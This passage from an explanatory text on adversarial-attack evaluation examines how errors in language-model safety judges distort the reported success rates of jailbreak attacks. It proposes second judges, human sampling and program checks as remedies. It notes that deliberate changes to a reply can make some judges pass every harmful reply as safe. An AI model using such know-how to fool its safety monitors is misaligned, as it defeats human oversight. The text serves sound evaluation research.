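The same judge makes a weak attack look almost five times as successful as it is and a strong one look slightly less successful than it is. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true success rate, but the error rates can differ between attacks.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the style of the replies raised the miss rate of common safety judges by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If two attacks each succeed half the time, but the judge misses 5% of one attack's successes and 29% of the other's, their reported success rates would be 47.5% and 35.5%, assuming no false alarms. A search would score the first attack 12 points higher even though the two are equally strong.

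They also found that deliberate changes to a reply could make some judges label every harmful reply as safe. Such changes would make an attack look unsuccessful, so a search that rewards reported success would favor false alarms instead. If a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, an attack that tries up to 100 strings per request and stops at the first reported success will record a false success on 63% of the requests it never really breaks.

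The remedy is similar to retesting a randomised model with fresh random draws. A second judge that the search has not used can score the saved replies, and people can read a random sample of them. The sample should include replies that the first judge rejected, because checking only accepted replies reveals false alarms but not misses.

#### Why this is harder than a norm ball

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. They point out that progress was slow even on small image perturbations, where the rules were simple, and warn that another decade of work could produce little.

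Checking whether an image attack succeeded within a norm ball requires only a distance and a label. With a language model, two people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, how complete it has to be, and whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. A hosted model may also change between tests, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the result.

Some attacks on language models can be scored without a judge. If an agent has to protect a secret code, a program can check whether the code appears in the agent's output. If the agent must not delete a particular file, the program can check whether the file still exists afterwards. These checks resemble the sandbox tests for PDF files, and a search can run them on every candidate. They cover only harms that leave a definite trace that a program can check.

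A query limit makes two attacks comparable in the number of attempts each gets, but a fair comparison also needs the same target model, requests and judge. Unlike a norm ball, a query limit doesn't restrict which inputs an attack can try, so the result measures success for a given number of queries rather than within a given set of inputs. Every string is allowed under any query limit, and an attack that fails after 1,000 queries may succeed after 10,000 without any change in the allowed inputs.

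### The five constraints compared

| Constraint | Way back inside the rules | What makes two attacks comparable | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges | Clip each setting | The same transformations and ranges | None per image; validity depends on well-chosen ranges |
| Perceptual distance | Approximate projection or a penalty | The same limit and the same separate network | A pass through a second network, which an attack may fool |
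| Human raters | None; discard rejected images | The same starting images, rating rule and effort | About $0.20 per image with four raters |
| Tests of function | None; discard broken files, or allow only safe changes | The same files, permitted changes, test and queries | An automatic run of each candidate, much slower than a classifier |
| Text with limited effort | Not needed; any string is allowed | The same target, requests, judge and number of queries | A judge model with errors that vary by attack, or a program where the harm leaves a definite trace |
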